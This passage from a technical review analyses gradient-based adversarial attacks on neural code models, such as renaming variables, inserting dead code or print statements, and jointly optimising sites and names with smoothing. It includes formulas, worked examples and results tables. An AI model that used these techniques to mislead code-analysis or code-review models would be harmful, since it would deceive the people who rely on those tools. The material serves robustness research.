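Both networks build the vector for a name from its characters instead of looking it up in a table of complete names. They use a convolution, a small network that slides along the name and reads a few neighbouring characters at a time. DAMP therefore represents each character as a one-hot vector and computes the first-order score for every possible character at every position. For a name of seven lowercase letters, it computes 7 × 26 = 182 scores instead of one for each of about eight billion possible names.

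This saving can introduce errors, which the attack needs further steps to correct. The convolution reads neighbouring characters together, so changes to several of them can interact, just as renamings of several variables can. Yefet and colleagues used a width of 1 and a depth of 3 for the GGNN, but GNN-FiLM needed a depth of 10.

The resulting names look like random typing. In the paper's examples, `source` becomes `ebwhajqa` and `builder` becomes `bzodhi`. They are legal identifiers, but a code reviewer would notice them sooner than `thisentry` or `orderedlist`, which DAMP chose for code2vec from names that programmers had used.

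Both networks performed the variable misuse task, which is to fill a blank with the right variable. The data consisted of about 220,000 graphs from 29 C# projects. Each test had two to five candidate variables, and DAMP was not allowed to rename either the correct variable or the wrong one targeted by the attack. An attack could otherwise succeed by making the right answer look unsuitable, so this rule forces it to work through a variable unrelated to the choice.

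In one example, a C# class builds properties, each with a getter and a setter method. The GGNN correctly filled a blank in the `GetGetter` method with `_getterBuilder`. When DAMP renamed the local variable `setteril` to `va` in a different method, the network instead predicted `_setterBuilder`, which would make `GetGetter` return the setter.

The graph covers a whole file, so a randomly picked variable may be far from the blank. Yefet and colleagues therefore let the attack try other variables if the first didn't work, which they hadn't done for code2vec. The baseline, CharBruteForce, changed every character of the name at random and had the same number of trials. The table shows the share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack.

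| Attack | GGNN (%) | GNN-FiLM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAMP, untargeted | 57.99 | 83.55 |
| Random characters, untargeted | 96.24 | 95.56 |
| DAMP, targeted | 69.00 | 87.62 |
| Random characters, targeted | 97.84 | 96.19 |

DAMP's untargeted attack changed 42.0% of the GGNN's correct answers, about eleven times as many as random characters, which hardly affected that model. Against GNN-FiLM it changed 16.5%, nearly four times as many as random characters. On code2vec the ratio was only 1.4, because random names also changed many of its correct answers. Random characters are a weak baseline, though, and a search that repeatedly varied its best string so far, using only the model's outputs, would have been a harder test of what the gradient adds.

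### Why the graph networks held up better

Under DAMP's untargeted attack, code2vec kept 6% of its correct predictions and the GGNN kept 58%. Yefet and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference: code2vec has fewer layers than the GGNN, far more possible answers, and far more parameters.

The number of parameters is their least convincing explanation. They argue that a larger model has a more complex loss and is therefore more vulnerable, and they put code2vec at about 350 million parameters, the GGNN at 1.6 million and GNN-FiLM at 11.5 million. But GNN-FiLM is seven times as large as the GGNN and resisted the attack much better.

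Most of code2vec's parameters are also in lookup tables. The code that Yefet and colleagues released allows for 1,301,136 names and 911,417 paths, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. The name table therefore has about 167 million parameters and the path table 117 million, together roughly four fifths of the model's total. The model reads at most 200 paths per function, so it uses at most 400 rows of the name table and 200 of the path table. The other rows don't affect that prediction, although the unused name rows give the attacker candidate names.

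While looking for defences, Yefet and colleagues trained versions of code2vec with vocabularies of 100,000, 50,000 and 10,000 entries. After an untargeted attack, 2.61%, 3.18% and 6.56% of correct predictions survived, respectively, compared with 6.00% for the full model. Cutting the vocabulary to 10,000 entries, less than a hundredth of its full size, therefore made almost no difference. Model size could still matter, because if the limit applied only to names, the path table alone would be about ten times as large as the whole of GNN-FiLM.

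The explanation from depth is better supported. code2vec passes each path through one layer before averaging, while the GGNN has six rounds of messages and GNN-FiLM has ten, so robustness rises with depth across the three models. But three models that differ in many other ways are weak evidence. Yefet and colleagues attribute the gap between the two graph networks mainly to GNN-FiLM's different messages, and they suspect that GNN-FiLM relies more on program structure and less on names. They tested neither idea.

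Depth may also have the opposite effect. A message travels one edge per round, so in a network with six rounds, renaming a variable more than six edges from the blank can't affect the prediction. Ten rounds should give an attacker more variables whose names can affect it.

The difference in task probably matters a good deal. An untargeted attack on code2vec succeeds if the model predicts any other label, even a similar one such as `getCount` instead of `count`. A graph network chooses among two to five variables, so it has only one to four wrong answers available. Even an attack that reduced it to uniform random guessing would leave between a fifth and a half of its correct answers intact.

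DAMP's untargeted attacks succeeded on 94.0% of predictions for code2vec and 42.0% for the GGNN. Its targeted attacks succeeded on 38.5% for code2vec, averaged over the ten labels, and 31.0% for the GGNN. The gap is smaller for targeted attacks, as expected if the number of possible answers explains much of it, because code2vec's long list of labels no longer helps the attacker. The targeted comparison is still uneven because forcing one specific label out of 200,000 is harder than forcing one variable out of a handful, so the similar success rates suggest that code2vec is easier to steer.

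A cleaner test gives different models the same task. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, trained code2vec, code2seq and a GGNN to predict the names of Java methods. They then renamed one variable at a time to a neutral name such as `var0`, without using gradients. On their largest dataset, this changed 42.06% of code2vec's predictions, 47.04% of code2seq's and 31.92% of the GGNN's. The GGNN was still more stable than code2vec, but by about ten percentage points, compared with about fifty under DAMP.

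That comparison understates the difference because it includes predictions that were wrong from the start, and these changed much more easily. DAMP's results count only predictions that were originally correct. For those, Rabin and colleagues found that renaming and five other harmless edits, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, changed between 10.45% and 42.86% of code2vec's predictions and between 1.90% and 8.58% of the GGNN's. A large gap remains even when both models do the same task, so the task can't be the whole explanation.

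Rabin and colleagues also varied the number of renamed variables in functions that had at least four. On the largest dataset, renaming three quarters of the variables instead of one quarter raised the share of changed predictions from 45.62% to 56.98% for code2vec, but only from 33.37% to 34.59% for the GGNN. This suggests that the GGNN relies less on names, perhaps because its graph also has edges that show how data flows between variables. However, the GGNN was also more accurate, with an F1 score of 55.23 against 37.65 for code2vec, and it may be more stable simply because it learned the task better.

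These results don't isolate a single cause, because the models in DAMP's experiments differed in task, depth, size and programming language, and in whether they read names whole or character by character. The attack's rules also differed. It could rename any variable in a code2vec program but had to avoid the most relevant ones in a graph, and it could try several variables only in the graph. The GGNN's 58% is a result for one network under one set of rules and does not measure the robustness of graph networks in general.

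### Transfer between models

Yefet and colleagues also intend DAMP for attackers who have only a similar model, but they found no significant evidence that adversarial examples transfer between models trained on the same data, for instance from GNN-FiLM to the GGNN. They give no success rates for transfer and call the question open. Still, these two networks shared their training data, task and way of processing names, so the conditions were about as favourable as they could be for an attacker without the target's weights.

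Whether a renaming attack also works on a second network may depend on the kind of name it uses. A string like `ebwhajqa` does not appear in anyone's code, so its effect must come from how one particular network processes those letters, and there is no reason to expect a second network to process them the same way. The link between `upperhexdigits` and `escape, by contrast, most likely comes from the training data, so another model trained on that data could well learn it too. TFIDF relies on this kind of link. It picks names without using a model, and those names produced the chosen label 28.2% of the time.

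## Filling blanks in a transformed program

DAMP's unused variable is a simple case of a more general attack, which first changes a program's structure and then chooses names for whatever the change added. Ramakrishnan and colleagues developed this attack in 2020. They allow eight kinds of change, such as adding a print statement or wrapping the whole function in a try-catch block, which handles errors. Seven of the eight leave a blank for a name or string, and one gradient step fills all the blanks.

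They call a program with blanks a sketch. Henkel (2022), in *Learning from Code and Non-Code Artifacts*, a PhD thesis by one of the team, gives the example of a short Java method that adds its parameter to a field. Renaming the parameter and adding a print statement produces this sketch:

```java
public void incrementWeight(double BLANK_1) {
    this.weight += BLANK_1;
    System.out.println("BLANK_2");
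}
```

There are two blanks to fill, and `BLANK_1` must receive the same name in both places.

Three of the transformations rename an existing local variable, parameter or field. Others add a print statement or a statement that never runs, `if (false) { int BLANK = 0; }`. The rest wrap the function in a try-catch block with a blank for the name of the caught error, replace `true` with a comparison such as `BLANK == BLANK`, or unroll a `while` loop by one step, which leaves no blank. Each transformation acts at one site, such as one of a function's local variables, which the attack picks at random.

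Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe all eight transformations as preserving the program's behaviour, but some do so only loosely. An added print statement produces new output. Renaming a field inside one method breaks the program unless the rest of the class changes too. Henkel's printed try-catch example has an empty error handler, which would hide errors that the original function passes to its caller, although the accompanying text describes a handler that passes them on. None of this affects the measured results, since the models only read one function at a time, but an attacker who needs working code would have to be more careful.

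### Enumerating structures and filling blanks

The *k*-transformation adversary is an attacker who may apply *k* transformations in sequence and fill the blanks with any names. Its goal is to make the loss on the correct answer as large as possible:

$$\max_{t_1, \dots, t_k} \; \max_{w_1, \dots, w_m} \; L\big(\text{fill}(t_k(\cdots t_1(x)), w_1, \dots, w_m), \, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original program, $y$ is the correct answer, the $t$'s are transformations, and the $w$'s are the names that go into the $m$ blanks.

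Algorithm 1 in the paper uses the gradient for only one of these two maximisations. Line 2 enumerates sequences of transformations and applies them to the program, which gives a set of sketches. Line 4 uses the gradient to fill the blanks in these sketches. The attack then selects the completed program with the highest loss.

The attack fills each blank using the first-order score, but it averages the gradients over the blank's occurrences instead of summing them. Averaging does not change which name ranks first, because it divides every candidate's score for that blank by the same number. Different blanks must receive different names.

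In DAMP's terms, this is a search with a width and depth of 1. The attack takes the top name for each blank without testing the runners-up, and it never computes a second gradient. One backward pass is enough for a sketch with five blanks, but the scores ignore interactions between the names. The scores also describe the loss only near the embedding of the placeholder that fills the blank, and a real name's embedding may be far from it.

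An attack can't use the gradient to choose transformations as it does to choose names. The model can compute a loss for a blend of two names, but there is no obvious way to blend a loop with its unrolled version, because the two have different syntax trees and different numbers of tokens. The transformations also happen outside the network. Separate programs (Spoon for Java and Astor for Python) edit the syntax tree, and further code converts the edited tree into the tokens or paths that the network reads. Backpropagation stops at the network's input, so it gives no derivative for these steps.

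Calling these tools is slow, which matters most when the attack runs repeatedly during robust training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore generate the sketches in advance, so only the filling step has to run alongside the model.

Some newer gradient-free attacks also separate structural edits from renaming. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, a language model makes structural edits, such as inserting dead code or reordering statements, and the attack replaces identifiers only if the best edited version fails to fool the target model.

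### Why the full problem is hard

Ramakrishnan and colleagues proved that finding the best attack is PSPACE-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Those problems include everything in NP.

The proof starts from a standard problem about finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time, moving between a fixed set of states, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. The problem is to decide, given a list of automata, whether there is a string that all of them accept. This problem is PSPACE-complete.

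In this construction, a sequence of transformations corresponds to a string. The program records the current state of every automaton, and each letter becomes a transformation that updates all the recorded states as the automata would on reading that letter. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer only when every recorded state is accepting. Then a successful attack exists exactly when the automata all accept some common string, so any method that always found the best attack would also solve the automata problem.

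The difficulty depends on allowing very long sequences. Take five automata that count letters in cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, each of which accepts only in the last state of its cycle. They have 28 states in total, but the shortest string they all accept has 2,309 letters. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used at most five transformations in their attacks, and choosing from eight transformations gives only $8^5 = 32{,}768$ sequences of five. The proof also needs transformations built for the purpose, unlike the eight in the experiments. So the theorem is a good reason not to expect an efficient exact method for the general problem, but it doesn't show that the five-step problem is hard to solve exactly.

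Brute force is infeasible at five steps mostly because there are so many ways to choose the names. A single sketch with five blanks has as many possible fillings as the sorting function has renamed versions.

### Random and gradient-chosen names compared

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested two models that predict a function's name, a sequence-to-sequence model (seq2seq) and code2seq. They applied each transformation separately to a test set of Java methods and filled its blank either at random or using the gradient. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost. Without an attack, seq2seq scored 37.8 and code2seq scored 41.4.

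| Transformation | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Add a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Wrap in try-catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
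| Replace `true` or `false` | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a `while` loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For parameters and local variables, nearly all of the damage comes from using the gradient to choose the new name. Renaming a parameter at random lowers either model's score by only 0.3 points, while a name chosen with the gradient lowers seq2seq's score by ten times as much and code2seq's by over fifteen times as much. These larger drops are still modest, at 8% of seq2seq's original score and 11% of code2seq's.

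Random names did far more damage to code2vec, where they changed about two thirds of the correct predictions. Several differences could explain this. The random attack here makes one attempt per function. F1 gives partial credit when only some words of the predicted name are wrong, and it also counts functions that the model had already got wrong. Seq2seq and code2seq split names into smaller pieces, so they may handle unfamiliar combinations better. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

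The gradient helps most when the attack inserts a try-catch, which removes no names. It adds 6.9 points of damage on seq2seq and 6.4 on code2seq, compared with about two points on each for renaming a local variable. This is probably partly because a try-catch can be wrapped around any function, while renaming requires a function with a local variable. The F1 scores cover the whole test set, so a transformation that rarely applies will look weak even if it works well where it does apply.

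Henkel concludes that choosing names by gradient is "strictly better" than choosing them at random, except for loop unrolling, where there is no blank to fill. The table shows another exception in field renaming, where code2seq loses 2.0 points whether the name is chosen by gradient or at random, although using the gradient more than doubles the drop for seq2seq. Henkel doesn't comment on this result, and it's hard to see why the gradient should make attacks on code2seq stronger when they rename parameters but not when they rename fields.

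The two methods also choose from different sets of names, so the gradient may not account for all of the difference in their results. The random method joins a random number of word pieces into one name, while the gradient method picks a single entry from the vocabulary. Neither method tests several names and keeps the best, so the table compares one random name with the gradient method's first choice. More trials would probably strengthen both methods.

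### One transformation and five

Ramakrishnan and colleagues then let the attacker choose among the transformations and apply up to five in sequence. These are the F1 scores on the same Java data:

| Attack | seq2seq | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| One transformation, random names | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| One transformation, gradient-chosen names | 23.3 | 24.6 |
| Five transformations, random names | 18.8 | 24.4 |
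| Five transformations, gradient-chosen names | 11.5 | 15.5 |

With a single transformation and gradient-chosen names, seq2seq lost 14.5 points. This is more than it lost to any one of the eight transformations in the earlier table, where the largest drop was 9.4 and the average was 4.3. A random choice of transformation would have given a drop near the average, so the attack must be matching the transformation to the function, as the maximisation over sequences requires, even though Henkel describes the choice as random.

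The same selection also helps the attack with random names. With this selection, random names lowered seq2seq's score by 8.3 points, compared with an average of 1.5 for the individual transformations. So a good part of the drop comes from trying different structures and keeping one the model handles badly, which requires the model's loss but not its gradient. Choosing the name with the gradient increases the drop by another 6.2 points for seq2seq and 4.9 for code2seq.

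Applying more transformations can make up for the lack of a gradient. Five transformations with random names hurt seq2seq more than one with a gradient-chosen name, and the two attacks damaged code2seq almost equally. However, a reader is more likely to notice five changes than one. Choosing the names by gradient in the five-transformation attack lowered F1 by a further 7.3 points for seq2seq and 8.9 for code2seq. The strongest attack removed 70% of seq2seq's original score and 63% of code2seq's.

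Henkel reports a similar effect across four datasets, two in Java and two in Python. Five transformations with gradient-chosen names lowered seq2seq's score by 21.3 points on average and code2seq's by 24.1. Henkel had expected code2seq to do better on every task because it was designed specifically for code and reads paths through the syntax tree. In the Java table, code2seq was weakest against the added print statement, which lowered its score by 10.2 points, compared with 6.1 for seq2seq. Reading the program's structure evidently doesn't stop a model from relying on a string unrelated to what the function computes.

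For the five-step results, Ramakrishnan and colleagues sampled 10 of the 32,768 possible sequences, because trying them all on a test set of 20,000 functions would take about 655 million gradient computations. Sampling more sequences took more computation, while the additional damage levelled off. That is reassuring about the sample size, but the best sequence for a given function could still be a rare one that a small sample is unlikely to include.

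All of these experiments used random sites. If a function has one influential variable and four unimportant ones, the attack usually renames an unimportant one, and even the best name may then have little effect. The scores therefore exclude any gain from also optimising the choice of sites, which Srikant and colleagues later did.

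## Choosing which names to change and what to call them together

The attacks described so far use the gradient to choose new names, but mostly pick the sites to rename at random. The gradient can also help choose the sites, because a single backward pass gives the derivatives at every position in the program.

### Ranking positions by the size of the gradient

A simple way to use this information is to favour the positions where the gradient is largest. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, describe such an attack on networks that infer types in JavaScript and TypeScript, such as whether a variable holds a number or a string. For each position $i$, the attacker takes the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the embedding there and adds up the absolute values of its entries:

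$$a_i = \|g_i\|_1 = \sum_j |g_{ij}|$$

The attacker then samples positions with probability proportional to these scores. Bielik and Vechev also use the score to find the parts of a program that matter to a prediction, so that the network can ignore the rest.

A large gradient means that the loss would change quickly if the embedding moved in the best direction. But the attacker can only move to the embeddings of real names, and there may be none in that direction. In the earlier worked example, the gradient for `array` was $(-0.3, 0.8)$, which gives a score of 1.1. Suppose the program also has a variable `temp` with embedding $(1.2, 0)$ and gradient $(1.5, 0)$. Its score is 1.5, so the attacker would pick it more often than `array`. However, changing `temp` raises the loss only if the first number of its embedding rises, and no name in the vocabulary has a larger first number. The first-order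 scores for replacing `temp` with `items`, `buf` and `ttypes` are −0.6, −1.8 and −3.3, so all three should lower the loss.

Scoring each position separately can also misrank variables. If a variable occurs twice, with gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, both positions score 1, but the gradients sum to zero, so renaming the variable has no first-order effect. An attacker can avoid both problems by summing each variable's gradients first and then ranking each variable by the first-order score of its best available name. This takes one multiplication by $E$ per variable and no further runs of the model.

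Bielik and Vechev raise a different objection, that gradients can guide the replacement of a single value, such as a name, but not of a whole sequence, such as an added block of statements. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' sketches solve only part of this problem, because they use the gradient to fill in the blanks but not to choose the structure. Bielik and Vechev's own experiments used random search for every kind of change, with up to 1,300 tries per prediction, so they didn't measure how much the gradient ranking helps.

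### One formula for both choices

Srikant and colleagues put the choice of sites and the choice of names into one optimisation problem. They write a program $P$ as a sequence of one-hot vectors, one per token, and add two sets of variables. The number $z_i$ is 1 if the attack changes position $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The one-hot vector $u_i$ gives the new token for that position. The changed program is

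$$P' = (1 - z) \cdot P + z \cdot u$$

where the dot multiplies each token's vector by that token's entry in $z$ or $1 - z$. The original token stays wherever $z_i = 0$, and $u_i$ replaces it wherever $z_i = 1$. The attack looks for the $z$ and $u$ that make the loss $L(P')$ as large as possible, subject to

$$\sum_i z_i \le k, \qquad z_i \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad \sum_w u_{iw} = 1, \qquad u_{iw} \in \{0, 1\}$$

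The paper itself minimises an "attack loss", which for an untargeted attack amounts to the same thing with the sign reversed.

In the paper's illustration, a function called `foo` sets `b = 0` and then `r = b + 5`. Its five sites are the two variables and three places where the attack could add a print statement. Renaming `b` to `world` and adding `print("set")` at the end changes the model's prediction from `foo` to `delete`.

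Taken literally, the formula causes some problems. `b` occurs twice, so the $z$ for this attack contains three 1s although the attack changes only two sites. Giving $z$ one entry per site works better, with all occurrences of a variable sharing that entry and the same new name. The constraints also allow two variables to receive the same new name, which could change what the program does. Finally, the formula restores the original token if $z_i = 0$, but where the attack doesn't insert a print statement, there is no original token to restore. An implementation has to handle these cases separately.

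Choosing sites as well as names makes the search space even larger. There are 15,504 ways to pick five sites in a function that has 20, and each requires choosing five new names.

### Relaxing both choices

Srikant and colleagues therefore use a continuous relaxation, which lets every entry of $z$ and $u$ take any value between 0 and 1. Each $u_i$ must still sum to 1, and $z$ must still sum to at most $k$. A variable can now be 30% renamed, to something that is half `items` and half `buf`. As with the fractional one-hot vectors behind the first-order score, the model can still compute a loss for such a mixture. The embedding that enters the model at site $i$ is

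$$(1 - z_i)\, e_i + z_i\, \bar{e}_i, \qquad \text{with } \bar{e}_i = E^\top u_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the current name and $\bar{e}_i$ is a blend of the proposed new ones. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to this embedding, summed over the site's occurrences, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = (\bar{e}_i - e_i) \cdot g_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{iw}} = z_i \, (e_w \cdot g_i)$$

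The derivative with respect to $z_i$ is the first-order score of the proposed name. The attack therefore favours sites where the proposed name scores well, which ranking by gradient size doesn't do.

The two choices can interfere with each other, though. Suppose the current proposal for `array` is 20% `items` and 80% `buf`, and $z_i$ is small. The first-order scores of these names were 0.54 and −0.5, so the blend scores −0.29. The next step will reduce $z_i$, although `items` alone would be a good choice. A smaller $z_i$ also slows improvement in the proposal, because $z_i$ multiplies the derivatives for the names, which vanish at $z_i = 0$. A good site can therefore drop out early and not return if its initial proposal is bad.

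### Stepping and projecting

The attack solves the relaxed problem with projected gradient descent. Each iteration moves $z$ and $u$ slightly in the direction that raises the model's loss. This usually breaks the constraints, so the attack then projects $z$ and $u$, moving them to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints. No constraint involves both $z$ and $u$, so the attack can project each separately.

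To project $z$, the attack first sets negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1. If the result sums to at most $k$, the projection is done. Otherwise, the attack goes back to the original $z$, subtracts the same amount $\tau$ from every entry, and again sets negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1. It chooses $\tau$ so that the result sums to exactly $k$.

Take $z = (0.9, 0.7, 0.4)$ with $k = 1$. The entries sum to 2, so the attack has to remove 1 in total. It subtracts $\tau = 1/3$ from each entry, which gives approximately

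$$(0.567,\ 0.367,\ 0.067)$$

If the last entry had been 0.2, an equal split would have made it negative. The attack would then set it to 0 and subtract 0.3 from each of the other two, giving $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$. With many sites, it isn't obvious which entries will end up at 0, so Srikant and colleagues find $\tau$ by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the right value. Ten halvings make the interval about a thousand times smaller.

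Projecting $u_i$ is similar, except that its entries must sum to exactly 1. The attack subtracts a number $\mu$ from every entry and sets negative results to 0. If the entries sum to less than 1, $\mu$ is negative, so subtracting it raises the entries.

The paper's appendix swaps the solutions for $z$ and $u_i$. As printed, the formula for $z$ forces it to sum to 1, whatever the value of $k$, and the formula for $u_i$ allows it to sum to as much as $k$. With $k = 5$, this would let the attack choose about one site and put up to five names there. The swap is almost certainly a misprint, because the appendix correctly states the problems these formulas solve just above them. The attack also became much stronger when Srikant and colleagues raised $k$ from 1 to 5, which suggests that their code used the right formulas.

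### Getting back to a real program

After the last iteration, $z$ and $u$ usually still contain fractions. Srikant and colleagues treat these as probabilities and draw a real program at random. With the projected $z$ from the example, the attack would change the first site with probability 57%, the second with 37% and the third with 7%.

If the sites are drawn independently, the limit of $k = 1$ holds only on average. No site changes in 26% of draws, exactly one changes in 50%, and two or three change in 24%. An attacker has to discard draws that exceed the limit and may want to draw several times and keep the best result.

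A more serious problem is that the best fractional solution may be far better than any real program near it. In the worked example, the real change in loss from replacing a fraction $z$ of `array` with `ttypes` is

$$2.2z - 2z^2$$

For `ttypes`, the loss increase peaks at about 0.61 when $z = 0.55$, then falls to 0.20 for the complete renaming. For `items`, the loss rises all the way to $z = 1$, where the increase is 0.36. The relaxed attack would therefore select a 55% renaming to `ttypes`, although a real program needs a complete renaming, for which `items` is better. Checking several draws against the model would not show that `items` is better if it had already lost its share of $u$.

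### Joint and alternating steps

Srikant and colleagues tried two ways of organising the iterations. Joint optimisation updates the sites $z$ and the names $u$ together, using the same gradient. Alternating optimisation improves the sites while holding the names fixed, then improves the names while holding the sites fixed, so it chooses names for the sites it has just picked rather than the previous ones.

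An alternating iteration takes about twice as much computation as a joint one, but Srikant and colleagues needed only three, compared with nearly ten joint iterations. They explain that joint optimisation tends to get stuck at poor solutions and that alternating explores more aggressively. Even with alternating optimisation, a site's proposed name can't improve if its $z_i$ has reached 0.

Without smoothing, the two methods performed about equally well in two of the four comparisons that Srikant and colleagues ran on Python and Java. Alternating was ahead by 1.6 and 2.7 percentage points in the other two.

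### Smoothing the loss

Srikant and colleagues found that the loss was jagged, in the sense that it rose and fell over very short distances. This is a problem for any gradient method, because the slope at one point may have little to do with the trend around it. They addressed it with randomised smoothing, which replaces the loss by its average over small random shifts:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}(z, u) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(z, u + \mu\, \xi)\right]$$

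Here $\xi$ is a random vector of length at most 1, and $\mu$, which now stands for the size of the shift, is 0.01. They estimate the average from 10 random shifts. The general version of the method also shifts $z$, but they found that shifting $u$ gave most of the benefit, so they left $z$ alone to save computation.

A one-dimensional example shows how such a small shift can matter. Suppose the loss is

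$$L(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

The overall slope is 1, and the ripples are only 0.01 high. But the derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. It has the wrong sign at about 47% of points, so an attacker who followed it would often step in the wrong direction. Averaging the derivative over shifts of up to ±0.01 gives a slope between 0.46 and 1.54, which always has the right sign.

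Smoothing on this scale removes only very local irregularities. Shifting $u_i$ by 0.01 toward a single name adds 1% of that name's embedding, and a random shift of the same size across the whole vocabulary moves the embedding about as far. Both moves are tiny compared with the distance between two names' embeddings, so smoothing does not correct the overshoot that makes `ttypes` look better than it is.

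Randomised smoothing is also the name of a defence that averages a model's predictions over random changes to the input and can certify that small changes won't alter the answer. Here the averaging only helps the attacker's search and provides no such guarantee about the model.

### How much site choice and smoothing each add

Srikant and colleagues tested these methods on sequence-to-sequence models that predict function names, one for Python and one for Java. They used only functions whose names the model had predicted completely correctly, about 2,800 in Python and 2,300 in Java. The attack could use six of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' eight transformations, all except try-catch blocks and loop unrolling. The baseline was Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack, which chooses sites at random. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, counted per word of the predicted function name.

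| Attack | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites | 19.87 | 37.50 | 22.93 | 33.16 |
| Chosen sites, joint | 23.32 | 41.95 | 23.26 | 33.65 |
| Chosen sites, alternating | 23.16 | 43.53 | 25.95 | 33.41 |
| Joint with smoothing | 23.95 | 48.70 | 26.71 | 38.30 |
| Alternating with smoothing | 30.25 | 51.68 | 29.08 | 40.53 |

The paper's abstract reports a 52% improvement over the baseline. That is the relative gain from 19.87% to 30.25% for one site in Python, the largest of the four gains. The others are 38% for five sites in Python, 27% for one site in Java and 22% for five sites in Java.

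Most of the 52% comes from smoothing. Choosing the site with alternating optimisation adds 3.29 percentage points, a relative gain of 17%. Smoothing then adds another 7.09 points. The same split for the other columns is:

| Setting | Added by choosing sites | Added by smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Python, 1 site | 3.29 | 7.09 |
| Python, 5 sites | 6.03 | 8.15 |
| Java, 1 site | 3.02 | 3.13 |
| Java, 5 sites | 0.25 | 7.12 |

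In Java with five sites, choosing the sites barely helped, adding 0.25 points, or about six functions out of 2,300. In Python, the benefit of choosing sites nearly doubled between one site and five. The small gain in Java therefore can't be explained only by five random sites being more likely than one to include an influential variable.

In one example from the paper, the Python method `__call__` takes parameters `*a` and `**ka`, loops over the keys and values in them, and stores each as an attribute. The random-site attack renamed the loop variable `key` to `save`, and the model still predicted `call`. With site selection, the attack instead renamed the parameter `a` to `copies`, which didn't change the prediction either. With smoothing, it chose the same parameter but renamed it to `datetime`, and the model predicted `create`. The attack succeeded in this case because it found a better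 name for a site it had already found.

Smoothing acts only on $u$, the choice of names, so it could be combined with randomly chosen sites, but Srikant and colleagues didn't test that combination. If it reached nearly 30% on Python with one site, choosing the site would hardly matter to their best result, whereas if it stayed close to 20%, smoothing would depend on good site selection. The parts may interact, because smoothing added only 0.63 points to joint optimisation in that setting, compared with 7.09 for alternating optimisation.

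The smoothed attack also computes ten gradients for each one the plain attack computes. Running the unsmoothed methods for more iterations doesn't seem to be a substitute, since they stop improving after three or ten. But an attacker could use the extra computation to restart the plain attack from several random starting points, and the results don't include that comparison.

Allowing more sites brings diminishing returns. The strongest attack on Python succeeded on about 50% of words with five sites and about 60% with twenty. The random-site attack levelled off only after about ten sites. This is consistent with the idea that choosing sites mainly reduces the number of changes needed, which matters to an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed.

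### How much of this is renaming

These success rates cover all six transformations, so they don't show how well renaming works alone. Srikant and colleagues also trained the model on code with all variable and parameter names replaced by placeholders, so that it couldn't learn to rely on them. Its F1 score fell only from 33.74 to 30.90, and the strongest attack did about as well as before, with success rates of 31.43% for one site and 48.54% for five. Much of the attack's strength therefore probably comes from field names and inserted code. On this model, choosing the sites added 4.88 points with one site but only 0.32 with five, while smoothing added 5.07 with one and 11.01 with five.

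Srikant and colleagues also report that leaving out print statements doesn't affect the success rate. That is true with five sites, where the strongest attack's rate falls only from 51.68% to 51.24%. With one site, it falls from 30.25% to 26.46%, a larger change than the gain from choosing the site in the main Python experiment.

Two other statements in the paper conflict with Ramakrishnan and colleagues' results. Srikant and colleagues left out try-catch blocks partly because they had a "negligible effect", but Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that wrapping a function in one damaged their Java sequence-to-sequence model more than any other single transformation. Srikant and colleagues also report that random names at random sites never changed a single output word in either language, even with five sites, whereas Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that randomly filled dead code alone lowered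 F1 by 4.0 points. An exact zero over thousands of functions is hard to believe, so the row for random names is a poor basis for judging how much the gradient adds.

Another team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), later tested the smoothed attack in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*. They applied it with five sites to 1,000 Python functions that a sequence-to-sequence model had named correctly. It changed 44.76% of the predictions, somewhat less than the 51.68% that Srikant and colleagues report. Zhang and colleagues counted whole predictions instead of words, which should if anything give a higher figure, because one wrong word makes a prediction wrong. The result still confirms that the attack is strong. In their printed example, the attack inserted a print statement and several branches that never run.

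### Relaxations that stay closer to real names

Later work on code has often relaxed the choice of names with Gumbel-softmax, a method that draws a random candidate at every step in a way that still allows gradients. The attacker keeps a probability $p_w$ for each candidate name and adds random noise $\gamma_w$ to its logarithm. The blend that goes into the model is

$$\tilde{u}_w = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_w + \gamma_w)/T\right)}{\sum_{v} \exp\left((\log p_v + \gamma_v)/T\right)}$$

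The noise is $-\log(-\log r)$, where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, the name with the largest entry is an exact random draw from the probabilities $p$. The temperature $T$ controls how close the blend is to a single name.

Suppose three names have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the noise in one step is −0.5, 1.6 and 0.2. The draw then selects the second name. With $T = 1$, the blend is about $(0.28, 0.64, 0.08)$. With $T = 0.1$, the second name has a share of 99.98%, so the model's input is almost a real name. This makes it much harder for the search to settle on, say, a 55% renaming to `ttypes`.

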